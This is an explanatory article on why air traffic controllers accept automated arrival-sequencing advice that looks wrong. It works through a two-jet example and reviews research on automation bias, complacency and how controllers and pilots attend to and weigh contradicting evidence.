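# Why air traffic controllers follow automated sequencing advice that looks wrong

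## How a controller receives and overrides a recommended landing order

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and bring them to the runway one at a time. At many busy airports, software called an arrival manager predicts when each aircraft will arrive, works out a landing order and shows it to the controller as a recommendation, or advisory. The controller may accept the advisory or override it, which means changing or rejecting it and acting on their own judgement. Overrides are the main protection against advice based on bad data. Researchers disagree about how often and why controllers fail to override advice that looks wrong.

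### The controller's job

Several controllers handle a flight in turn. En route controllers work in regional centres and handle the high-altitude part of the journey. Approach controllers normally take over within about 40 miles of the airport, according to *Air Traffic Controllers*, a 2012 page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They guide aircraft by radar and sequence the arrivals. Tower controllers then give the clearance to land.

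Sequencing means deciding the order and spacing in which aircraft reach a runway or a fixed point on the route. It is necessary because arrivals converge from several directions at different speeds, and each aircraft must stay clear of the turbulent wake of the one ahead. The gap depends on which type of aircraft follows which. *Design Principles and Algorithms for Automated Air Traffic Management* (Erzberger, 1995) uses spacing tables in which a large jet such as a 737 needs 135 seconds behind a heavy jet such as a 747, while a heavy jet needs only 89 seconds behind a large one. The order therefore changes how many aircraft a runway can take in an hour.

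Controllers can do all this without software. *An Information Tool for Planning in Air Traffic Control* (Gronlund, Canning and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which twelve en route controllers, all instructors at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) academy, planned arrivals into Dallas/Fort Worth while a colleague carried out the plan. Each flight had a paper strip listing its details. The planners grouped the strips by destination, then ordered each group by arrival time at a fix, a set point on the route. Ten of the twelve built their sequence from the strips without using the radar. The researchers had to pause the simulated traffic to get this behaviour, because planners in a pilot study who first saw the traffic already moving went straight to keeping pairs of aircraft apart.

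Five of the twelve later tried a simple tool that sorted aircraft by time or distance to the fix. They finished a first plan in 541 seconds on average with the tool and 766 seconds without it, a difference of marginal statistical significance. The colleague who carried out the plan rated the workload at 44.9 out of 100 with the tool and 63.6 without. Ratings of the plans themselves did not differ significantly. The group was very small, but the result helps explain why a controller would want such a tool. It does not show whether the controller would catch a bad sequence, because the researchers planted no errors in the tool's output.

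### From predicted times to a sequence

Erzberger's paper sets out the arithmetic for a scheduler that NASA and the FAA were then building. The software starts with an estimate of when each aircraft, flying unhindered, would reach the gate between en route and approach airspace. Where two aircraft would cross the same gate too close together, it moves the second one back. It then adds the normal flying time from gate to runway and ranks all the aircraft, from all the gates, by the result. This gives a first-come-first-served landing order. Finally it stretches the times to respect the spacing rules, working down the list from the first aircraft:

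scheduled time = the later of (the aircraft's own earliest time) and (the scheduled time of the aircraft ahead + the required gap)

Controllers have to delay each aircraft by the difference between its scheduled time and its earliest time. Approach controllers absorb part of this delay, up to a set maximum, and en route controllers absorb the rest farther from the airport. The software repeats the calculation every 30 to 60 seconds.

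The software may deliberately break from first come, first served. If a heavy jet and a large jet would arrive together, landing the large one first gets both down 46 seconds sooner, based on the 1995 figures. So when a controller sees the nearer aircraft listed second, the order may look wrong but still be a good one.

Erzberger's scheduler also freezes the landing order when an aircraft is 17 to 25 minutes from the gate, because controllers need time and airspace to carry the order out. Freezing it later would allow more accurate estimates of arrival time, since their error grows roughly in proportion to the flying time that remains. A controller can unfreeze the order and change it, but Erzberger notes that controllers avoid this where possible because it generally adds workload and creates complex control problems.

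Tools now in service work similarly. The US tool, Time-Based Flow Management, builds a time-ordered sequence from estimated arrival times, wind forecasts, flight plans and the desired spacing, according to the FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)*. European arrival managers show the controller a "time to lose" or "time to gain" for each flight. Under Europe's ATM (air traffic management) Master Plan, the controller chooses whether to turn the aircraft off its direct path, lengthen the route, change its speed or put it in a holding pattern. The on-screen advice can be very short. In an example from the reference article *Arrival Manager (AMAN)*, "L2" means that the flight needs to lose two minutes. Some versions also propose a specific speed.

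On the ten-level scale of automation in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an arrival manager sits at about level 4, where the computer suggests one course of action and a person carries it out. At level 5 the computer would carry out the suggestion itself once the person approved, and at level 6 it would go ahead unless the person vetoed it in time. An arrival manager often has no "accept" button. The controller follows its advice by giving pilots one spoken instruction after another, and following a bad sequence can take more work than ignoring it.

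Controllers are not always free to ignore the recommended order, though. The FAA's *Section 1. General*, part of its rules for controllers, requires staff to display the schedule on the radar screen during metering, when the tool assigns crossing times, and to meet those times within one minute either way. The facility in charge of the metering makes any changes to the schedule and must first coordinate them with the affected sectors.

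### Sequence, conflict and flow

Software also gives controllers other kinds of advice, and most experiments on accepting and rejecting advice used those kinds. Conflict advice concerns two aircraft that software predicts will come closer than the required minimum distance. It may only warn, or it may propose a new heading or height. Flow advice concerns whole streams of traffic and aims to match demand to capacity, for instance by assigning times at which aircraft cross set points. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* covers this technique. Based on Pope's account in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (2026), the FAA's new SMART system also falls under flow advice, since it supports scheduling and rerouting recommendations that local managers decide on.

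Sequencing overlaps with other control tasks. The FAA classes its sequencing tool as flow management, and a controller who is building a sequence is also keeping pairs of aircraft apart. But the tasks differ in a way that affects how far a finding about one applies to another. Gronlund and colleagues distinguish tactics, which deal with the present moment and usually two aircraft, from planning, which looks further ahead and involves more aircraft. A missed conflict can be judged by whether the two aircraft kept the minimum distance, but a sequence is better or worse by degree, and the controller may never learn what a better one would have saved.

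### A worked example

Suppose two jets of the same type, B and C, approach from different directions and must pass the same point on final approach. There is no wind, and both fly at a constant 250 knots (nautical miles per hour) up to that point. B is 30 miles from the point and will take 30 ÷ 250 × 60 = 7.2 minutes to reach it. C is 42 miles away and will take 10.1 minutes. Controllers must keep them at least 3 miles apart, a distance an aircraft on final approach at 140 knots covers in 1.3 minutes. B is nearly three minutes ahead, so neither aircraft needs a delay.

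The arrival manager puts C first because it is still using an old speed for C from earlier in the flight. Any speed above 350 knots would put C ahead of B, since at 350 knots C would cover its 42 miles in 7.2 minutes, the same time as B. If the controller follows that order, B cannot pass until 1.3 minutes after C, at 11.4 minutes, and has to lose about 4.2 minutes.

| | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|
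| B passes the point at | 7.2 min | 11.4 min |
| C passes the point at | 10.1 min | 10.1 min |
| Next aircraft can pass from | 11.4 min | 12.7 min |
| Delay to B | none | 4.2 min |

The radar screen shows the evidence against the order: B is 12 miles closer than C and flying at the same speed. The two jets are the same type, so swapping them doesn't reduce the spacing they need. But they are on different routes, so the controller has to estimate the distance along each path and project both aircraft forward while watching the other traffic. Catching a rare sequencing error requires extrapolating complex trajectories and detecting unexpected, infrequent events, and the National Research Council lists both among controllers' weak points.

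How easily the controller can spot the error depends on how the software updates its times. If the tool has frozen the order but refreshed the times, B's label will show about four minutes to lose, which is odd for the nearer aircraft. If the tool still calculates the times from C's old speed, that clue disappears. Assuming C is flying at 420 knots, the tool would predict its arrival in 6.0 minutes and give B a slot at 7.3, so B would seem to need almost no delay. The controller would then discover the real delay gradually, as C failed to arrive when predicted.

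Losing 4.2 minutes is a lot this close to the airport. B would have to average about 158 knots over its last 30 miles, or fly about 17 extra miles at 250 knots. No aircraft would land at 7.2 minutes, and the next aircraft in line would move back by 1.3 minutes if it is close behind. Erzberger analysed rush traffic at a large airport and found that a lost landing slot added two to four times its own length in delay to the aircraft further back. At that rate, the 1.3 minutes would become roughly 2.6 to 5.2 minutes, shared among flights that had no part in the mistake.

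C and B still pass the point 3 miles apart, as the rules require. The wrong sequence adds risk indirectly, because B flies extra miles through busy airspace and the extra instructions take up the controller's time. A wrong sequence is therefore often inefficient well before it is unsafe, and a controller can follow the advice to the end without a conflict alarm or an incident to report.

To override the recommendation, the controller lets B continue and brings C in behind it. This saves B 4.2 minutes, but B then crosses the point 4.2 minutes ahead of schedule. If the point were an FAA metering point, where the tolerance is one minute, the controller would have to get the schedule changed or miss the assigned time.

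### What an override requires

An override takes four steps, and advice can survive by blocking any of them.

1. **Looking.** The controller has to look at the information that could contradict the advice, here the positions and speeds of B and C. The attention explanation places the failure at this point: after a long run of good advice, people stop checking.
2. **Noticing.** The controller has to register the discrepancy, the mismatch between the advisory and the radar picture. That takes some expectation of one's own to compare the advice with. On the dependence explanation, a controller who has let the tool do the planning has no such expectation, and may also have no other sequence ready to use.
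3. **Judging.** Having noticed that B is nearer, the controller has to conclude that the tool is wrong and is not making a clever swap. The decision explanation holds that the advice itself tilts this judgement, so that contrary evidence counts for less than it should. The rational explanation also puts the weight here but denies that anything has gone wrong: if the tool is nearly always right, siding with it can be the better bet, and so can skipping the check.
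4. **Acting.** A controller who is sure the tool is wrong still has to depart from it, perhaps call a traffic manager, and answer for the result. The social explanation says that this is where some overrides die.

The opposing view is that controllers get through all four steps too readily, and throw out advice that was sound.

Four terms recur in the research, two for behaviour and two for its supposed causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong advisory although available information contradicts it, as when the controller delays B to let C through. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when the arrival manager drops an aircraft from its list and the controller leaves no gap for it. Automation bias is a tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Complacency is checking automation less often than its reliability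 (the share of cases in which its advice is correct) and the stakes call for, so a controller who seldom checks an excellent tool on a low-stakes matter is not necessarily complacent. A single commission error does not establish either bias or complacency, since the controller may have checked the advice, correctly judged it wrong and still not overridden it.

"Visibly wrong" can also mean either that an observer with the same display, and usually with more time and knowledge of the answer, can see the error, or that the controller noticed it. Gronlund and colleagues use the observer's standard when they define "cognitive rigidity" as sticking with a plan when an outside observer judges that the evidence calls for changing it. An experimenter who plants an error and counts the people who follow it uses the same standard. Researchers can't tell from the count alone whether a controller never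 looked at B's position or saw it and chose C anyway. For that, they need a record of where the controller looked or what the controller believed at the time.

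## The attention explanation: controllers stop checking the advice

The attention explanation holds that a controller who delays jet B to let jet C through never compared their positions, rather than comparing them and misjudging. The arrival manager had been right for months, and the controller had other work to do. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), gives the fullest version of this explanation. It reviews experiments on people who supervise automated systems or take advice from them, and concludes that attention plays the central part in what goes wrong.

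### How reliable advice loses its checks

According to the attention explanation, each correct landing order from the tool gives the controller a little more reason to expect the next one to be correct, and each check that finds no error seems in hindsight like wasted effort.

The controller also has to answer pilots, keep aircraft apart and arrange handovers with the neighbouring sector. Attention is limited and the software seems to be handling the sequence, so the controller concentrates on the manual work and compares the recommended order with the radar less often or less thoroughly. This does no harm while the tool is right. Suppose it then puts C first because of an old speed. The contradiction is on the screen, but the controller's next proper check comes too late or not at all.

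Parasuraman and Manzey add a feedback loop. With a reliable tool, skipping a check almost never has a bad result, so people learn to skip checks. When they notice a failure, they resume some of the checking. The strength of the effect depends on the person (their attitude to technology, how tired they are), the tool and the workload.

Sequencing looks like a bad setting for this loop. The corrective half works only when somebody notices a failure, and a wrong landing order can easily pass unnoticed. The controller then experiences it as one more success.

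The review also joined two lines of research. People who studied complacency had mostly asked whether someone watching an automated system notices when it breaks. People who studied automation bias had mostly looked at decision aids, and treated following bad advice as a mental shortcut, a rule of thumb like any other. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap. Both turn up in novices and experts, and both depend on how much attention people give to the raw information behind the tool's output. Someone who makes an omission error doesn't look because no warning appeared. Someone who makes a commission error doesn't look, or doesn't look hard, because a recommendation did appear. Either way the tool's output has taken the place of the check. (Critics dispute whether "complacency" is a fair word for this.)

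Much of the evidence on competing tasks comes from a laboratory exercise very different from a controller's work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people with no flying experience three tasks at once: keeping a marker on a target, managing fuel, and watching a set of engine gauges that an automated system was supposed to correct. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between 87.5% and 56.25%. Participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the automation's failures, and those with varying reliability caught about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

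So the participants could spot the failures, but stopped doing so when the automation behaved consistently and they had other work. This fits the attention account well, and a simple lack of skill cannot explain it.

*Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested whether participants monitored the gauges poorly because the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. The study had only twelve participants, again non-pilots. With the gauges moved to the centre, they still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and better when it varied. The central position did not make them attend to the gauges, so the fact that something was on the radar is not enough to show that the controller saw it.

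Both experiments used automation that failed far more often than an arrival manager could and still stay in service. Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies that users should check a tool even less if it fails only once in several months. That seems plausible, but it is a long extrapolation from half-hour sessions in which something went wrong every few minutes.

### Controllers with a failing conflict aid

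Experienced controllers also miss more when an aid fails than they would have without it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with controllers at the full-performance level, meaning they were qualified to work every position in their area. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposal under which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of one another. The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between pairs of aircraft.

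In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

The comparison with manual work makes this result useful. Controllers miss some conflicts even without an aid, so we could learn little from a count of misses with a faulty aid alone. In this research, similar controllers facing the same problem did better without the aid than with it when it failed. Parasuraman and Manzey also support their account with eye-movement data from this research. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar.

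*Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2010) measured a similar loss. Twelve full-performance-level controllers each worked four 30-minute scenarios, in which they controlled some aircraft as usual while others manoeuvred freely and were not their responsibility. With reliable conflict prediction, controllers found conflicts faster and more accurately than they did by hand. They detected only 25% of conflicts when the aid was prone to missing them, and 50% when it was prone to false alarms. With twelve participants, those percentages rest on a small number of events, so the difference between them deserves little weight. The drop from reliable to unreliable automation is much less likely to be due to chance.

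*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, an earlier conference paper on the same question (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), reports the difference between misses and false alarms only as a marginal trend. Two of its other results don't fit easily with a simple explanation based on trust and gaze: controllers' ratings of their trust in the aid did not differ, and neither did their eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft. Controllers weren't responsible for those aircraft, so the gaze result doesn't settle how closely they watched their own traffic. Trust ratings stayed level even though detection got significantly worse with the imperfect aid and controllers said they felt more confident about working without it. If attention drives the failures, asking controllers whether they trust a tool may be a poor way to find out whether they are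 checking it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to landing orders. In the experiments on missed conflicts, controllers made omission errors, meaning they failed to find something the aid had left out. An arrival manager usually fails by showing a wrong order, which the controller can check against the radar. The error could be easier to catch because the advice itself points to B and C, or harder because a complete, tidy list has no obvious gap to investigate. The false-alarm condition is closer to the case of a wrong landing order because the aid displayed something untrue. Conflict detection suffered in that condition too, but neither paper shows how often a controller would carry out a wrong instruction.

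### What controllers look at

Researchers can observe, at least roughly, whether controllers check the advice by tracking where they look. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tracked the gaze of sixteen certified en route controllers at the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City. The controllers worked at two levels of traffic with three sets of equipment: paper flight strips; an electronic list of flights that indicated conflicts; and a full decision tool, which predicted conflicts and let the controller try out a change of route or height before making it.

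Two people worked each sector. The radar controller keeps aircraft apart minute by minute. The data controller assists, plans further ahead and watches the radar as a backup. Each participant did both jobs, and the eye-tracking analysis covered their work as data controller.

With paper strips, data controllers fixated more on the radar than on the second screen, where the tool would later appear. With the electronic list the two screens did not differ significantly. With the full tool the balance reversed: data controllers looked at the tool more often than at the radar, and each look lasted longer. (The second screen also showed the researchers' own questions about the traffic, which inflated its count, though by about the same amount in every condition.)

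As automation increased, they also looked less at the data blocks, the labels beside each aircraft on the radar that show details such as its height and speed. In the example of B and C, a controller would see from C's label that it is flying at 250 knots and could not reach the merging point first.

Willems and Heiney point out that the radar controller then gets less help in scanning the radar. That may matter more for overrides than the change in any one person's gaze. When two controllers work a sector, either can notice a discrepancy, but an aid that occupies one of them with planning makes that controller less likely to do so. Willems and Heiney also found that situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where the traffic is and where it will be next, tended to fall with more automation. The pattern was inconsistent, though, and in one comparison the limited tool did worst.

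These results don't demonstrate complacency. The researchers did not vary the tool's reliability or plant errors in its advice, so there was nothing for the data controllers to miss. The controllers had also never used the tool before, and people learning new equipment look at it a lot. Where expert observers saw any difference between the equipment sets, they rated performance as better with more automation. The pattern of attention doesn't quite fit complacency either, since a complacent person neglects the automation because they assume it is working. These controllers gave the automation more of their attention and the raw traffic less. That could make a bad landing order just as hard to catch, but it would happen because the tool is interesting or demanding enough to draw attention away from the traffic.

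Heavier traffic moved the data controllers' focus back towards the radar, whereas busy participants in the gauge experiments had to look somewhere else. A busy controller may well be looking straight at B on the radar while working out how to keep it clear of a departing aircraft. This doesn't check the landing order unless the controller also compares B's distance with C's, so time spent on the radar is a weak measure of how well someone is checking a sequence.

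A more recent experiment tracked people's gaze on particular aircraft. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025), 24 university students practised for an hour and then worked through six 16-minute radar scenarios without automated advice. The researchers examined two conflicts built into the hardest scenario and found that the students failed at them in different ways.

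| | Easy conflict (two aircraft) | Difficult conflict (three aircraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft came too close, if nobody acted | 140 s | 240 s |
| Looking time on those aircraft, students who solved it | 36 s | 69 s |
| Looking time on those aircraft, students who failed | 16 s | 82 s |
| Average number of instructions, students who solved it | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Average number of instructions, students who failed | 0.1 | 0.7 |

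Only eight of the 24 students solved the easy conflict. The other sixteen gave only one instruction between them, and they had looked at the two aircraft for less than half as long as those who succeeded. They missed the pair even though, across the scenarios, students spent 83% of their on-screen looking time inside the active sector, where the conflicts were.

About half the students solved the difficult conflict, and those who failed had looked at the three aircraft for at least as long as those who succeeded. Navia and colleagues conclude that the students who failed had detected the problem but could not plan a way out of it. They inferred this from gaze and instructions, since they did not ask participants when they noticed each conflict.

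People fail to look even when they have no tool to rely on, so a controller who overlooks B has not necessarily become less attentive because of the arrival manager. Looking time can also be a result of noticing a conflict as well as a cause. A student who suspects that two aircraft will meet keeps watching them, so the figures for the easy conflict would be much the same even if the first glance determined whether students noticed it. Professional controllers also scan more efficiently than beginners, so they may need a quite different number of seconds.

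*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional controllers used tools that failed in ways they could see. Twenty controllers at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, seventeen of whom provided usable data, handled dense en route traffic for eight minutes with several automated aids, eight minutes without them, and eight minutes with the aids back but malfunctioning. In the last phase, software that was supposed to separate aircraft by small speed changes marked pairs as dealt with when they were still in conflict. The symbol on the label contradicted the tracks on the screen, which is close to what a controller sees when software recommends a bad landing order.

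Borghini and colleagues recorded brain activity to estimate five mental states, including attention and workload. Better performance was associated with stronger links among the five, so on this evidence attention matters only as part of a wider pattern. The experiment also doesn't show whether controllers checked the false symbols. The performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and how fast the controller answered a pop-up question, and didn't specifically measure whether controllers caught the malfunctions. All the controllers went through the three phases in the same order, so any effect of the malfunctions can't be separated from the effect of having already worked for sixteen minutes.

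### People who check and still follow the advice

The attention explanation has difficulty accounting for people who look at the contradicting information and still follow the advice. To study them, researchers need a task in which they know exactly what a person has to check. The best examples of such tasks come from process control, the supervision of industrial and life-support systems.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated life-support system. When something broke, a decision aid named the fault and recommended what to do. Participants could open the system's readings before acting on the advice. Because the researchers knew which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, they could compare the readings each participant opened with the ones they should have opened. Gaze studies of controllers usually have no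 such standard for how long a controller should have looked at B.

Participants checked too little, by this standard, while the aid was right. At some point the aid gave a false diagnosis, and those who accepted it had generally been among the less thorough checkers. So far this is just what Parasuraman and Manzey would predict, and it ties a commission error directly to missing checks. The link was loose, though. Bahner and colleagues describe the error as a possible but not inevitable consequence of complacency, because poor checking did not always end in a wrong action. (Participants who had met failures of the aid in training checked more.)

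In a follow-up, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran two experiments with the same sort of task. The first compared aids that took over different amounts of the work, and found complacency and automation bias regardless of how much the aid did. The second followed how people's behaviour changed with experience of the aid, and found that a failure affected behaviour more strongly than a run of good advice did. When people notice an error, it can therefore undo much of the neglect that the feedback loop has built up.

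Incomplete checking could not explain all the commission errors in these experiments, because some people accepted a false diagnosis after going through the readings that refuted it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a person could also make such an error by taking in the contradicting reading but discounting it, or by opening the reading but failing to process it. They compared the second case to looking without seeing.

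Airline pilots do something similar. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 experienced pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator that included several awkward events involving the autopilot. The pilots often failed to check the small text indicators that show which mode the automation is in. At other times they looked at an indicator but did not process it deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft. The instruments were familiar to them, so inexperience with the display can't fully explain these lapses, although the researchers also blamed poor displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the more complex modes.

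There is a good case that looking at a reading without taking it in is still a failure of attention. People usually attend to what they look at, but not always, as seemed to happen with the gauges in the centre of the screen. Someone who opens a reading while thinking about the next task, or because a procedure requires it, may look at it without taking it in. They can't then weigh it wrongly as evidence, because they never considered it. The failure happens at the noticing step, before any judgement about whether the tool is right.

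The opposing view is that the advice shapes the controller's judgement before they look at the radar, by determining what counts as an answer. A controller who has just seen "C first" naturally asks whether the picture fits that order. C is approaching at a decent speed on a clear route, which fits well enough, so the controller sees nothing alarming and moves on without comparing the two distances. On this view, calling that inattention obscures how the recommendation directed the controller's attention.

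Both descriptions can fit the same glance, and a log of what people opened can't show which is right. Asking the person immediately what the reading showed would help. If they can't say, the information probably didn't register. If they report it correctly and explain why they thought it didn't matter, they noticed the discrepancy and dismissed it. This method is imperfect because people forget quickly and tend to reconstruct what they must have seen. The question may also prompt them to make the check the researcher is asking about.

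It seems right to count it as an attention failure when someone looks at a reading but it doesn't register, but this extension makes the attention explanation harder to test. In its simple form, the explanation predicts that people who follow bad advice will have looked less, which records of their checks could disprove. Bahner and colleagues found the predicted pattern in their records of what participants had checked. Once the explanation also covers people who looked at everything, a full record of checks no longer counts against it, and almost any commission error can be attributed to inattention after the fact. The explanation stays testable only if researchers measure separately whether the person looked and whether the information registered.

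The attention explanation does not cover discounting. A controller may be able to say that B is 12 miles closer than C and that both are flying at 250 knots, but still bring C in first, assuming there is probably a reason for the arrival manager's sequence. This controller has noticed the problem, so closer attention would not have changed the result.

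## The decision explanation: advice changes how evidence is weighed

The decision explanation covers controllers who, like some participants in Manzey's experiments, take in the contradicting evidence and follow the advice anyway. According to this explanation, they treat the recommendation as evidence and give it too much weight, so the contradiction on the radar has to be stronger than it should be to change their minds.

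### Automation as a mental shortcut

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed this explanation in the 1990s, mainly from research on flying. People who can't examine everything rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good enough answer for little effort. One such rule is "do what the computer recommends", which usually works because the computer is usually right, but fails when the computer is wrong. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper on airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

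That phrase covers both failing to look, which the attention explanation already describes, and letting the advice determine how to interpret the radar picture. Only the second failure needs a separate explanation, and even Skitka's own experiments gave conflicting results on how often it happens.

Mosier (2009) argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that even experts may not be safe from such a crude rule. A pilot who judges height by looking out of the window relies on fallible natural cues, and experience makes that judgement fast and accurate. With instruments, the pilot has to check that the readings agree with one another and with what the situation should produce, and a single reading that doesn't fit can invalidate the whole assessment. This takes step-by-step analysis, but designers make displays easy to take in at a glance, which encourages quick pattern recognition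 instead. An arrival manager's list seems open to the same problem. Its order and times usually agree with each other, so it looks right until the controller compares it with the positions and speeds on the radar.

Advice also tends to arrive early, which gives it an advantage over later evidence. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a review for the FAA, describes experiments by Lehner and colleagues on military intelligence analysis. Participants gave more weight to new evidence that supported their existing beliefs than to new evidence against them. The review also covers a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which pilots used a flight-planning tool. When the computer suggested a route early on, the pilots leaned towards it, even in a case where the software modelled the situation poorly and suggested a bad route.

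Arrival managers often put controllers in the same position. The controller sees the recommended order many minutes before the aircraft converge, when the radar evidence about which aircraft will arrive first is still weak. By the time the evidence is strong, the controller may have been thinking of C as number one for 15 minutes.

### The false engine fire

The best-known evidence for the decision explanation comes from the 1998 paper by Mosier and colleagues, in which professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew a simulator that reproduced part of their job. The automation falsely reported an engine fire, but several other indications that should accompany a real fire were missing.

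A false message led virtually all the pilots to shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), or all of them, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. The other cockpit indications did not support the shutdown.

Afterwards, pilots justified the shutdown by describing indicators that had confirmed the fire, although no such indicators had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports it in both this study and a follow-up with crews, published in 2001. She interprets it as evidence that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see.

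If she is right, the advice changed what the pilots took the contrary evidence to be, not just how much weight they gave it. But the pilots gave these accounts after the event, and at least two other readings fit them. A pilot may never have looked at the other indicators and later filled the gap with what a fire normally looks like. Or a pilot may have seen that they were missing, acted anyway, and remembered the episode in a way that made the action seem sensible. The first is a failure of attention and only the second is discounting, but we can't tell from the pilots' recollections which reading is correct.

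A pilot who doubts a fire warning might still shut the engine down as a precaution, because ignoring a real fire can kill everyone on board. The phantom memories count somewhat against that explanation, since pilots who thought they were just being cautious would have had no need to recall confirming signs. A recommended landing order is not as urgent as a fire warning. A controller who doubts it can usually take another ten seconds to compare B with C, so the engine-fire result shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often controllers would follow a bad order.

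More experienced pilots in the 1998 study showed a stronger tendency towards automation bias, according to the 2012 review by Mosier and colleagues. They also cite work by Riley (1994), who found experienced pilots more likely than students to go on relying on automation inappropriately after it had failed. These comparisons do not show that experience caused the difference. They do make it risky to assume that a result found only in students must shrink in professionals. (The 1998 experiment also varied whether pilots expected to have to justify their performance, which bears on the social explanation.)

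### Students who knew the gauges were right

Unlike the pilots, who had to decide how far to believe each source, participants in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 knew exactly which source to believe. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates did a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them which button to press. There were 100 events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were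 always accurate.

On average, participants obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly half obeyed five or all six, and only one person obeyed none. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six, whereas people without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Overall, people with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for people without it.

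A follow-up with 144 students compared people working alone with pairs in which one person flew and the other helped to monitor. Participants obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average, and having a partner made no significant difference.

These are very high rates of commission error. The students had been told that the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when the two disagreed. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

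That pattern looks like a shortcut, because people can follow a rule of thumb without a considered belief behind it. Students who made more commission errors were also more likely to agree that the aid had made them more accurate and had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. But the researchers did not record whether anyone looked at the right gauge before pressing the wrong button. The students were also busy with the joystick, so the result fits equally well with their never having checked.

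### When both sources are in plain view

Skitka designed three further studies to close this gap. She reasoned that if people discount contrary evidence, they should favour the computer even when that evidence is in front of them, but if they only fail to check, the preference should disappear once checking is unnecessary.

The studies used written scenarios. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a two-engined aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer identified engine 1 as the one on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. In one question, the computer was described as correct 50% of the time and the gauges 80% of the time. The other scenarios concerned a car with a possible engine fault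 (69 students) and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students).

Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so there was no meaningful preference in any scenario. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Some individuals consistently favoured the computer, and others favoured the gauges just as consistently. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look for the other information, and that people do not automatically discount that information when they have the computer's advice.

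This is serious evidence against the decision explanation, and it comes from one of the people who developed it. It rules out a general prejudice in favour of computers, at least among these students. It is weaker evidence about working controllers. The scenarios spelled out the conflict between the sources and stated how reliable each one was, and the students had no other tasks and no history with the aid. A controller who has watched an arrival manager produce sound sequences for months has a habit of agreeing with it, and the landing order comes without a reliability figure. The scenarios removed the conditions under which people use shortcuts, so it is not very surprising that the students didn't use one.

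Pilots facing a live conflict between indicators respond less consistently. Mosier describes an experiment that she and colleagues published in 2007, in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from cockpit information. They noticed when the information conflicted and responded sensibly by taking longer, looking at more of it and double-checking more often. Under time pressure, though, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

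Skitka's car and reactor scenarios suggested another reason people obey bad advice. In both, one source called for action while the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students tended to side with the source that called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges pointed to one. The preference was strongest when doing nothing could release radiation. In the car scenario, it appeared when stopping was safe and disappeared when the driver would have to stop in a dangerous neighbourhood.

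Automated aids usually recommend an action, while a normal gauge reading does not. Some of what looks like deference to automation, perhaps including some of the engine shutdowns, could therefore be a preference for acting. The same preference would make a controller more likely to slow B, because the arrival manager recommends a change and the radar picture only suggests leaving B alone. The effect is probably weaker than in the reactor scenario, because controllers issue instructions all day and both aircraft need some handling whatever the order.

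### A model of advice as a brake

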